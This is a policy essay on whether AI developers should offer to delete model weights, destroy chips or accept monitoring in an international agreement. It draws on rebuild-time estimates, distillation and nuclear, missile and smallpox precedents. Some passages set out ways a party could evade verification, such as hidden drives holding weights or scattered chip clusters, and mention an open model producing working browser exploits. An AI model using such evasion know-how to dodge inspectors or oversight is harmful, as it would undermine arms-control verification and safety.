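A team that has trained a model once can skip much of the work the second time. Most of the computing that AI companies buy goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explains in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers want to be sure they have the right algorithms before they pay for a long training run. After a deletion, the giver still knows how those experiments turned out. If the experiments used three-quarters of the original computing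 (an invented share), the giver could repeat the project with the remaining quarter.

Developers guard this knowledge closely. When the research organisation METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim, quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have had little reason to withhold this information if chips were all that mattered.

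Outsiders have rebuilt leading systems, or come close. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes with several times less computing power. A system's original developers should be able to rebuild it faster.

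Saved data helps too. The giver may still have its cleaned training text, its human ratings, and its environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring for reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, according to 凤凰网科技. This data is stored in files, as the weights are, so an offer could require the giver to delete both, but hidden copies of the data would be as hard for a verifier to rule out as hidden copies of the weights.

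An intermediate checkpoint saves even more time. If one from four-fifths of the way through a run survived, the giver could finish the run in 29 days instead of 145 in the example with 100,000 chips. A surviving base model, which has finished pre-training but not the later stages, could be nearly as useful. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer Z.ai as saying of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 that "every gain comes from post-training" on the base it had already used for GLM-5.2.

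AI companies use their best models to speed up their own research, so a party that deletes its weights loses that help. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the speedup was noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected it to grow. An open-weight model would replace some of the lost help.

At a rough guess, a large developer with its records intact could probably have a comparable model again in two to four months. This allows a few weeks for pre-training on 100,000 or more chips, and most of the rest for reinforcement learning and tests, which the developer cannot shorten much by adding hardware.

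### Better algorithms shrink the run

The run also gets smaller each year, because researchers find ways to reach the same ability with less computing. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that the amount needed fell about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 5×10^26 FLOP today would become much easier to replace:

| Years of progress | FLOP needed | With 100,000 chips | With 20,000 chips |
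|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5×10^26 | 145 days | 2 years |
| 1 | 1.7×10^26 | 48 days | 8 months |
| 2 | 5.6×10^25 | 16 days | 80 days |
| 3 | 1.9×10^25 | 5 days | 27 days |

A giver with few chips can sometimes rebuild sooner by waiting before it starts training. With 20,000 chips, it would finish in two years if it started at once. If it waited about eight months for better methods, it would need only another eleven months and would finish about five months earlier. So a verifier who finds no training under way just after the deletion can't conclude that the giver has abandoned rebuilding.

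The threefold estimate is more than two years old, and newer evidence doesn't support a single replacement. One reason is that many improvements help large runs far more than small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: dividing a model into experts might save 10% on a run of 10^20 FLOP but make a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A rate measured on the largest models would then be too high for a giver with only a few chips.

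There are also signs that large developers are progressing faster. Nesov guesses that new methods that became available during 2026 alone cut the training compute needed by about a factor of three, so a model like Fable 5.0 would now take 10^26 FLOP instead of 3×10^26. According to IT之家, McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to algorithms and expects it to speed up as AI does more of the research. For a large developer, threefold a year is probably too low an estimate now, though nobody outside the companies has the data to say by how much.

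The size of a training run can also be misleading because some developers train less efficiently than others. According to Transformer, Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. A giver with better methods could match Grok 4 with a much smaller run, so a verifier should estimate how much compute it would take to reproduce the deleted model's abilities now, rather than how much the original run used.

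Treaties that limit the size of training runs have the same difficulty. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a training run that now takes 5×10^26 FLOP would fit under the 10^24 limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in less than six years, and one that takes 10^26 would do so in a little over four. The agreement would therefore restrict research on algorithms as well. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulators lower their usual threshold from 10^26 to 10^25, partly because the higher one would miss some capable models.

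McCandlish's disclosure led backslashN to question AI 2040's Plan A, which would publish algorithmic progress on the assumption that inspectors can monitor every cluster large enough to use it. If leading models need less computing power than the plan's designers thought, smaller hidden clusters become dangerous sooner. Nesov answers that whether they do depends on how much computing power the most dangerous abilities require. That seems right, but a giver that keeps all its chips has more computing power than any plausible threshold from the first day.

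### Open-weight models as a floor

The giver can download the best open-weight model on the day it deletes its own, so it doesn't have to wait for its new model to be ready.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A US government that didn't trust a Chinese model for sensitive work would therefore have a weaker model to fall back on than China would.

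The gap between open and closed models changes from week to week. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when it came out, and the lag then grew by a day every day because no better open model appeared. If an agreement stopped new open releases while closed models continued to improve, the gap would keep growing, but the floor set by existing open models would stay where it was.

Open models were further behind on other measurements. Epoch AI found that they had lagged by an average of four months since January 2026 on its own index, a gap similar to the one in ability between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable as GPT-5.2 from the previous December. In CAISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2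 matched a model from February.

Some of these scores may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the test questions are public, but by eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can prepare their models for public questions, deliberately or not. A drafter who wants one estimate of the lag for an offer made today could reasonably use three to seven months, and longer for unusual tasks.

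Even the floor includes some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help with such work and block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models CAISI used for comparison.

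The giver would lose very little of its ability to deploy agents at scale. The previous section's estimate of 12.5 million agents rests largely on measurements of open-weight models, which the giver could still run after deleting its own model. The number of agents would stay the same, but each would be somewhat less capable.

### Rebuilding from a downloaded model or saved answers

A giver can also download the open-weight model, train it further on its own data, and then run reinforcement learning in its own environments. GLM-5.3 shows how much a developer can gain without training a new base model. If this extra training took 10^25 FLOP (an invented figure), the formula gives three days on 100,000 chips or two weeks on 20,000, although reinforcement learning would probably lengthen both times.

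How far the kept chips get the giver depends on the base model it downloads. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use a model's pre-training results to forecast how strong it will be after further training. A weaker base is therefore a handicap, but later training can make up for it. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 on the measure of pre-training, yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 scored 137.

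A developer could also train a new model on the deleted model's recorded answers, a method called distillation. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the computing a developer needs several-fold, though it admits its evidence is patchy. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training text, but its developers also used other improvements, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. If the true saving were fivefold, the 145-day run on 100,000 chips would take 29 days.

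A model can learn from another model with fairly few of its answers. Other developers' models have learned from DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens of its output, which is around 16 gigabytes of plain text and fits on a memory stick. The Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which is less than DeepSeek's servers generated in a day in early 2025. The logs of a giver that ran a popular service probably contain far more output than it needs, including the model's intermediate reasoning, which developers often hide from customers.

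The giver's chips could quickly train a new model on these logs. Training a model with 32 billion active weights on 100 billion tokens takes about 2×10^22 FLOP, or 40 minutes on 20,000 chips. An offer to delete weights should therefore cover recorded answers and any data sets the deleted model generated, though it can't cover answers that customers have already saved.

The copy would be worse than the original, particularly if it were much smaller. DeepSeek-R1, which uses 37 billion weights for each token, scored 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. A 32-billion-weight model that had learned from it scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion weights scored only 33.8%. Copies also tend to do better on the tests their developers were targeting than on other work.

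The giver cannot ask a deleted model new questions. According to Epoch AI, a model still needs large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well in many different settings, but the giver has kept the chips and environments needed for that training.

All of this favours whoever has the most computing power. Epoch AI concludes overall that companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power probably can't keep up with them through copying and clever algorithms. A giver that deletes its weights but keeps ten times as many chips as its rival is therefore likely to pull ahead again.

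### When deleting the weights alone buys something

The benefit of deletion lasts at most until the giver trains a replacement or someone else releases an open-weight model of the same ability, whichever comes first. For a public model in December 2026, each would probably take a few months. If the rival mainly fears what the giver will train next year, deletion is a poor concession, because the giver could start training its next model the same day.

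Deletion is worth more if the lost model was far ahead of any open one. Raschka's figures cover only models that the public could use, and laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government that deleted a secret model a year ahead of everything available for download would give up abilities it could not get back from the internet. It could still train the model again within months if it had the chips and the right people, so its rival would gain only a pause.

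The pause lasts longer if the giver has little know-how. A state that stole or bought its best model, or took it over from a company whose researchers then left, would have to repeat the experiments behind it. These can take a lot of computing even for developers who are good at copying. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still use much more computing on experiments than on their final training runs. A verifier should therefore find out who trained the deleted model and where those people work now.

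Even a delay of a few months can matter. In 2025 MIRI's drafters thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. Losing three months would use up half of that lead. In a crisis, three months could let inspectors reach the giver's data centres before a more powerful model existed, or give software companies time to fix weaknesses that the deleted model had found.

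Deleting the weights also sets a developer back further if it has few chips. A developer with 20,000 H100s would need five months to repeat a training run of 10^26 FLOP, and four years to repeat one of 10^27 FLOP unless its methods improved. With a million H100s, the first run would take three days and the second a month.

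## How earlier arms agreements chose between material, machines and information

Governments had to choose between controlling objects and controlling information when they dealt with nuclear weapons, missiles and smallpox. Each case has rough counterparts to chips, weights and know-how, though no earlier case matches AI exactly.

| Case | Closest to chips | Closest to weights | Closest to know-how |
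|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals of 1946 | Uranium, thorium and dangerous plants: an international agency would take them over | Finished bombs: the United States would give them up once controls worked | Nuclear science and engineering: the United States would share them in stages |
| South Africa, 1990–93 | Highly enriched uranium: kept under inspection | Bombs and design papers: destroyed | Experience of the staff: kept |
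| Missile treaty of 1987 | Missiles and launchers: destroyed | Nuclear devices and guidance parts: kept | Missile designs: kept |
| Smallpox | Laboratories: kept | Virus samples: destroyed or moved to two sites | Genetic sequence: published |

### The proposals of 1946

In January 1946 a US government committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. They answered in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

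The consultants first tried to design a system of inspection but decided that inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves much the same work as making explosives for bombs, so inspectors would have to judge what a lawful plant was really for. One uranium diffusion plant would need an estimated 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the plant's operators, and the consultants doubted that such capable people would want a job looking for bad faith.

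The consultants chose to focus on uranium because every route to a bomb began with it. They included thorium because a state with some uranium could use thorium to make more explosive material. Knowledge was harder to control, since scientists around the world already understood the basic physics, and the consultants thought any attempt to suppress research was bound to fail. They therefore proposed that an international agency control the world's uranium and thorium and run all the dangerous plants, while nations kept most research. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever their stated purpose.

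This idea applies well to chips. If a country has agreed to give up all its AI chips, a verifier who finds a large cluster has found a violation. If the country may keep some chips to serve customers, the verifier also has to find out what those chips are doing, which is the kind of inspection the consultants wanted to avoid.

Barnard and colleagues also separated the American lead into knowledge and physical facilities. The United States could share its knowledge in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first stage might save a well-equipped rival up to one year out of five. Plants and stockpiles would take much longer to move or duplicate, so the United States would keep an advantage during the transition. The agency would eventually spread its plants around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, other countries would have similar ones.

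Bernard Baruch, the US representative, presented a version of this to the United Nations that June. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), made control of raw materials "a keystone of the plan" and proposed that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) calls the plan revolutionary and says it failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

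The plan failed because countries disagreed about who would go first and who could punish whom, so its failure is little evidence of whether controlling uranium would have worked. It also had advantages that a plan for chips would lack. Uranium and thorium had few commercial uses in 1946, so an agency could have taken them over without disrupting much business. *The Baruch Plan* estimated that a country that seized one of the agency's plants might need 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret. A government that had kept its model's weights could run the model the same day it took back its data centres.

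The consultants could also ignore amounts of uranium too small to matter for a bomb. Physics sets the minimum amount that matters, which changes slowly. The minimum number of chips for a dangerous task depends on the task, may be as low as sixteen, and falls as algorithms improve.

The 1946 report proposed something similar to chips with built-in locks. The agency would supply nations with "denatured" nuclear fuel, which would be useless for bombs until someone removed the added material. The consultants thought a state that diverted this fuel from a power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons. Three months after the report, Baruch told the United Nations that the public seemed to have overestimated denaturing as a safety measure. A drafter should probably be as cautious about chip locks until hostile engineers have had a chance to break them.

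### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered the dismantling of six finished bombs and an unfinished seventh. Working in secret, engineers melted down the highly enriched uranium (HEU), the explosive material at the core of each bomb, and returned the last of it to the country's atomic energy corporation in September 1991. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arrived that November to check the country's nuclear material, but de Klerk did not reveal the bombs' existence until March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying the programme's documents.

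South Africa kept its highly enriched uranium (HEU). Albright estimates in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) that the country had made about 990 kilograms, including 385 in the seven bomb cores. It later used much of its stock as reactor fuel and to make medical isotopes. At the end of 2014 it still had 700 to 750 kilograms, including enough fresh, highly concentrated material for about four cores of the original size. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019), South Africa regards the stockpile as a strategic national asset. The energy minister confirmed in 2024 that the country still had HEU, according to Bloomberg's *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says* (2024).

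The inspectors had to establish that South Africa had declared all of it. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small amount rich in uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and a large amount of waste with less of it. The uranium-235 has to balance:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in products + uranium-235 in waste + losses

Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that oversaw the dismantling, explains why this was difficult. The waste filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the HEU did, but nobody had measured it carefully because it was worth so little. If the cylinders held 2,000 kilograms of uranium-235 (an invented figure), a 3% error would leave 60 kilograms in doubt, more than one bomb needs. A verifier who counts chips from sales records has the same problem, because they too must look for a small difference between large totals.

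The inspectors' first results, in IAEA's *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* (1992), showed apparent discrepancies. The team then used the plant's operating records, including those from shutdowns, to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have made, which gave them a second check that didn't depend only on the balance. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concluded that both results were consistent with the declaration. The whole process took 21 months.

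The check also took some luck. In recollections published by PNNL, a US national laboratory, one inspector says that South African staff had kept 15 years of operating records against the rules, and that the check would have been impossible without them. The FBI and foreign agencies dated samples of the paper to check that the records were authentic. According to Albright, inspectors and South African staff later spent years measuring traces of HEU in thousands of waste drums, which added a little to the declared total.

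There was much less evidence about the bombs. The dismantling records were brief handwritten lists, and nobody had recorded what happened to the parts of the first device. These gaps mattered less because a hidden bomb would need a core of highly enriched uranium, and the inspectors had accounted for the uranium. Similarly, a verifier who has accounted for all the chips can worry less about hidden weights.

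But the margin for error was far larger in South Africa, where an average core held 55 kilograms of HEU, nearly 6% of everything the country had produced. For a giver with 20 million chips, the sixteen that could run about ten agents are less than a ten-thousandth of 1% of its stock, and no count of chips could be that accurate.

A drafter could borrow the IAEA team's definition of destruction. One of its tests was whether restoring an item would be faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. South Africa's two underground test shafts passed a similar test after workers filled them with sand and concrete. By the IAEA team's test, crushed chips would count as destroyed. Chips in storage would not, nor would deleted weights if a late checkpoint survived.

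The team also recommended that South Africa destroy the remaining drawings and sensitive parts but keep its archive for another three months in case questions came up. Some of the records that could prove the bombs were gone could also have helped someone build new ones. An AI developer can more easily separate the records needed for proof from the information needed to rebuild. It can delete the weights and keep their fingerprints, along with logs of how much computing each training run used.

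As far as anyone knows, South Africa has not gone back to making bombs, though it kept the material and people who knew how. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* notes that its remaining abilities made it a possible exporter of nuclear technology and expertise. South Africa gave inspectors a standing invitation to go "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", as Stumpf puts it. It convinced others partly because it no longer had much reason to want the bomb. The threat it had feared from Soviet-backed forces in Angola was gone, and the government wanted to end the country's isolation. A state that gives up its AI lead because it fears a rival would have more reason to cheat, and its rival would know that.

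South Africa also had chemical and biological weapons programmes, but according to *Lessons Learned Dismantlement South Africa's Biological, Chemical and Nuclear Weapons*, only the nuclear dismantling went through international verification.

The HEU was also easier to watch than working chips would be. It sat in storage, where inspectors could seal it and return later, or went into a reactor that gradually used it up. Chips that a giver keeps for civilian use would run all day, and forbidden work would not wear them out any faster.

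### The missile treaty of 1987

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By mid-1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles and their launchers. But each country could remove a missile's nuclear device and guidance parts before destroying it. The United States rebuilt warheads from its Pershing II missiles as aircraft bombs.

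Each side declared where its missiles were, and the other sent inspectors to check. Inspectors mostly counted and measured missiles, and left the search for secret sites to satellites and spies (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*).

The treaty also placed up to 30 monitors outside a missile plant in each country. They watched the perimeter and inspected anything leaving through the gates that was big enough to contain a banned missile, with an X-ray scanner if necessary, but they never went inside. The Soviet plant needed watching because it still made a permitted long-range missile with a stage that looked much like one from a banned missile.

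The INF Treaty was easier to verify because it banned the whole class of missile. Inspectors who found one did not have to determine whether it exceeded a limit, and anyone developing a new one would have to test it in flight, where radar could track it. Baker found only one accusation of serious secret cheating under the US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties that had extensive inspections. It came twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, when the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring had been good enough.

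The count missed some missiles, though. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had Soviet-made SS-23s, a type the treaty banned, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before it signed. A verifier who counts chips only inside the giver's borders could likewise miss chips held by the giver's allies.

Getting rid of the nuclear material has been harder than destroying the missiles. In the 1990s the United States and Russia promised not to put some of their weapon material back into weapons, and they eliminated part of it. That effort has stalled, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026). Russia suspended a plutonium disposal agreement in 2016 and formally left it in October 2025.

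The INF Treaty is the best precedent for an offer to give up chips and keep the weights. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed the missiles and launchers, which were large, expensive and easy to count, and kept the warheads, which could not reach distant targets on their own. Similarly, weights lose most of their uses without a large cluster.

But both sides still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so neither was giving up its nuclear power or had to worry much if the other hid a few missiles. A side that kept a warhead could also move it to another missile or an aircraft, but couldn't copy it onto every launcher it found, as a party that kept its model weights could copy them onto any chips it found.

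Small items are also harder to monitor. The monitors at the factory gates could ignore anything too small to contain a missile, but a server with eight AI chips fits in a car, and a drive with a copy of the weights fits in a pocket. Baker notes that even for missiles, the negotiators of a later treaty dropped gate monitoring because it was reportedly expensive and not very useful.

### Smallpox

Smallpox virus is more like model weights than uranium is, because anyone with a small sample can grow more. When the World Health Organization (WHO) declared the disease eradicated in 1980, it had already been asking laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. By the mid-1980s only two laboratories officially had any, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Both collections still exist, the Soviet one now in Siberia, and WHO teams inspect both sites regularly. Governments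 have repeatedly put off destroying the samples, partly so scientists can use the virus to test vaccines and drugs.

WHO could inspect the two smallpox collections, but it relied mainly on laboratories to report any other samples. In July 2014, American government scientists clearing out a storage room in Bethesda, Maryland, found six forgotten vials of smallpox, apparently from the 1950s. Two still contained live virus. The United States had no reason to hide them, and an honest AI developer could just as easily overlook a checkpoint on a backup drive.

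The Soviet Union may have deceived WHO. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, moved to the United States in 1992 and later said that the programme had produced smallpox by the tonne. If so, the country that held one of the two official collections was also running a secret weapons programme with the same virus. A jointly guarded copy of a model's weights would give a verifier no better assurance that no other copy existed.

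Still, the arrangement has been useful. Nobody is known to have caught smallpox since 1978, when the virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England. Keeping the virus in fewer laboratories reduces the chance of an accident or theft, even if the official list of samples is incomplete. An agreement that reduced the number of places holding a model's weights could have the same benefit without proof that all other copies had been deleted.

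Making the smallpox virus no longer requires a sample, however. In 2018 researchers at the University of Alberta reported making horsepox, a related virus, from a public genetic sequence. They bought ten long pieces of DNA from a commercial supplier for about $100,000 and assembled the virus inside cells infected with another poxvirus. The smallpox sequence has been public since the 1990s, so destroying the last samples would not rule out the virus's return. WHO forbids all laboratories except the two official ones from holding more than a fifth of the smallpox genome, and DNA suppliers can screen orders for dangerous sequences.

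For AI, the nearest equivalent of rebuilding the virus is retraining a deleted model from know-how and saved data. That still takes a great deal of hardware, whereas the horsepox team could order its DNA like any other laboratory supply. Giving up chips as well as weights would therefore delay a party trying to rebuild its model much more than destroying virus samples would delay a competent virologist trying to rebuild the virus.

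A hidden copy of the weights is also less dangerous in one respect than a forgotten vial of smallpox, which can spread from person to person after a single accident. The weights do nothing until someone loads them onto suitable chips, though sixteen chips are enough for some tasks.

### How far the nuclear lessons transfer

Baker argues that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification if governments prepare for it. He compares the main obstacles to ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. AI companies may object to revealing where their data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Developers may fear that inspectors will learn their secrets, but American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads under soft covers that hid the design. Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspecting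 large data centres would cost about the same as, or less than, the nuclear inspections countries already accept.

He also finds that the strongest inspection system for each type of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure, while weaker ones have failed. Until the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on sites that countries had declared, and Iraq came close to building a bomb in secret, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting. Governments then agreed to give inspectors wider access, but each country had to accept the new terms separately, and some still haven't. An AI agreement should therefore include access to undeclared sites from the start.

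Baker recommends developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. He also recommends setting up a limited inspection system early and making it easy to expand, because all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. This second recommendation is especially relevant to weights, because custody has to begin before training does.

The best objection to using nuclear inspections as a precedent for AI is that they succeeded by tracking a material that cheats needed in quantity, could not copy and found hard to handle without leaving traces. In Iran, inspectors sampled three suspected sites and found uranium particles at all of them. Inspectors cannot swab a room to find out whether a computer there once held a copy of a model. Baker acknowledges that AI has no obvious equivalent of such sampling, and that nuclear agreements offer no precedent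 for checking how someone uses software. He limits his case to training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips.

This objection seems right for weights, because Baker's evidence gives a verifier little help in finding a hidden copy or the few chips needed to run it. The objection is much weaker against an offer to give up chips. Chips leave no radioactive dust, but Baker notes that their supply chain is more concentrated than the one for nuclear material.

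The nuclear record also gives less confidence that inspectors can prove something is absent than that they can check what a country has declared. Baker points out that hardly any country has tried to run a secret weapons programme under the stronger IAEA system, so the system's clean record comes from very few tests. The agency is also slow to conclude that a country has no undeclared nuclear activity. In 2021, 132 countries had both a standard inspection agreement and the stronger one, and the agency had not yet reached that conclusion for 60 of them.

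## Choosing what the offer contains and in what order

An offer can cover the chips, the weights or both, or it can leave both in place under inspection. The table compares these four packages for the giver in the earlier examples, which has 20 million H100-equivalents. The giver's best model already exists, so nobody can prove that no copies remain.

| | Chips only | Weights only | Both | Both kept, under monitoring |
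|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities the giver loses | Training a new leading model, mass use, and most improvement of the old model | None for long; its agents are somewhat weaker until it retrains | The same as for chips only, and a few copies now means a few copies of an open-weight model | None; inspectors restrict training and improvement for as long as they have access |
| What inspectors must verify | The count, the destruction and all new purchases | That no copy survives anywhere | The chip count and the absence of copies | The count, what every chip is doing, and what data leaves each site |
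| What the likeliest undetected violation leaves | 20,000 to 300,000 hidden chips and a model to run on them | One hidden drive, and with it everything | The same as for chips only | The same hidden chips, plus some misuse of the visible ones |
| How soon the abilities return | Within a year if suppliers sell to the giver, many years if they refuse | The same day from a hidden copy, or two to four months by retraining | As for chips only, plus the retraining time if no copy survived | As soon as the giver expels the inspectors |
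| Cost to the giver | Up to $625 billion of hardware and most of its AI services | A few months of its lead | Both of these | Secrecy, some research and the inspections themselves |

Giving up only the chips removes most of the giver's abilities if the count is accurate enough. Suppose the count misses 1.5% of the chips, or 300,000. Running together, they could repeat a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven weeks. With 20,000 hidden chips, the same run would take two years. Whether this package ends the giver's ability to train leading models or only hampers it therefore depends on the accuracy of the count. Power use makes the larger stock easier to detect, because 300,000 H100s draw 210 megawatts. To avoid detection, the giver would have to scatter the chips and link the sites, or leave them switched off until it was ready to break the agreement openly.

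Deleting only the weights is the smallest of the real concessions. The side that deletes them keeps every machine it needs to catch up, so it loses only a few months, or no time if it has hidden a copy on a single drive.

Deleting the model weights as well as destroying the chips reassures the rival less than one might expect, because the rival has to assume that a copy survived. Deletion is still worth asking for. A giver without data centres has little legitimate use for a model that once served millions of people, so it loses almost nothing by deleting it. If no copy survived, any hidden chips can run only open-weight models. A legal duty to delete also gives a nervous official a reason to refuse if someone asks him to hide a copy.

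Monitoring both the chips and the weights costs the least, but it leaves the giver with the most capability. If audits were off by 6%, the error that Dean and Larsen think is achievable, the giver could misuse the equivalent of 1.2 million of its 20 million chips. Using that computing power for one efficient training run would be awkward, because the giver would be diverting a little time from each of thousands of machines. The bigger weakness is that the giver can end the arrangement at any time. A million chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in two weeks, so the verifier would have to respond within days.

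### Destruction as a signal

Part of the case for destroying chips in public is that it is expensive. Any state can promise to give up advanced AI, including one that plans to cheat. But a state would crush several hundred billion dollars of hardware in front of foreign inspectors only if it badly wanted the deal.

But a cheat may badly want the deal too. A giver that hides 1.5% of its chips still destroys the other 98.5%, so it loses about $616 billion, compared with $625 billion for an honest giver. If it expects its secret chips to give it a decisive advantage over a rival that has relaxed, it might value the deal more than an honest giver would, so the rival can learn very little from the price alone.

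Destroying chips is convincing because crushed chips can't train anything, whatever the giver intends. Political scientists distinguish between sinking costs and tying one's hands, and destruction is useful mainly as the latter. A verifier should therefore judge an offer by how much computing power it removes and how hard that power is to replace, not by what the chips cost. Otherwise the giver could scrap old chips it was about to retire and cite their original price.

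The obvious objection is that hardly any government would make such an offer. Some invented figures show the trade-off. Suppose a rival thinks the giver is as likely to be honest as not, and estimates how readily each type would offer destruction or monitoring:

| | Destruction | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an honest giver would offer it | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that a cheat would offer it | 2% | 40% |
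| If the offer comes, chance that it is honest | 91% | 67% |
| Chance of getting an honest offer at all | 10% | 40% |

A rival that insists on destruction can believe any offer it gets, but it probably won't get one. A rival that accepts monitoring is four times as likely to get an honest offer, but there is a one-in-three chance that whoever makes the offer is cheating. Which is better depends on how much damage a cheat could do. The rival should hold out for destruction if hidden chips could be used to do something irreversible, but holding out would be foolish if they would only narrow a commercial gap.

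The giver can make destruction easier to accept without making it meaningless. It can destroy its chips in instalments, so that no single step requires a great deal of trust. It can instead send them to a third country, which keeps them out of its reach for as long as the host refuses to give them back. Its government can also buy the chips from their owners first. The country as a whole still bears the cost, but the companies have less reason to fight the deal or to lobby the next government to reverse it.

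### What the MIRI draft chooses

Monitoring is the preferred approach in the published plans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft whose counting methods earlier sections used, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until researchers could make such systems safe, which might take decades.

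The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. For models that already exist when the agreement begins, it would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. A developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP would have to report it beforehand, accept monitoring and use only methods from an approved list. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP, so nobody could lawfully train another model like it. But existing models would stay in use, including ones trained with hundreds of times as much computing as the 10^24 limit.

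The drafters think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research that the agreement would ban, few enough to cover with interviews, informants and intelligence agencies. They also think that tracking only new chips would be inadequate, even if new chips soon outnumber the old ones. The danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, which doesn't fall as the monitored stock grows.

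The drafters considered scrapping the chips. They accept that leaving them in place could let a state break out quickly, and that decommissioning both the chips and the factories that make them might delay a breakout by a decade or more. They decided against it because they wanted an agreement that governments might sign, and because people could go on using existing models safely. They are optimistic that good verification and the will to enforce the rules would stop a state from breaking out.

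That optimism depends heavily on enforcement. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 limit in about seven hours and 10^26 in a month. The draft starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, which rarely change a government's mind in a month, and then allows states to escalate to other means of disrupting the project. Against a violator with large data centres, the other members would probably have to escalate almost at once.

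The MIRI draft also contains a warning that matters more now than it did in November 2025. Its framework focuses on preventing training, but the draft says that if someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments must also control inference, which would require more invasive measures. It says the same of AI that can do a large part of AI research, because such AI could find more efficient algorithms to make up for the limits on hardware.

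A year later, both conditions look much closer to being met, because the best models can break into the UK institute's hardest simulated network and help AI companies with their own research. It's debatable whether a simulated break-in amounts to catastrophe, but anyone drafting an offer today shouldn't assume that existing models are safe to leave running. The offer should list which weights may run, where, and for whom.

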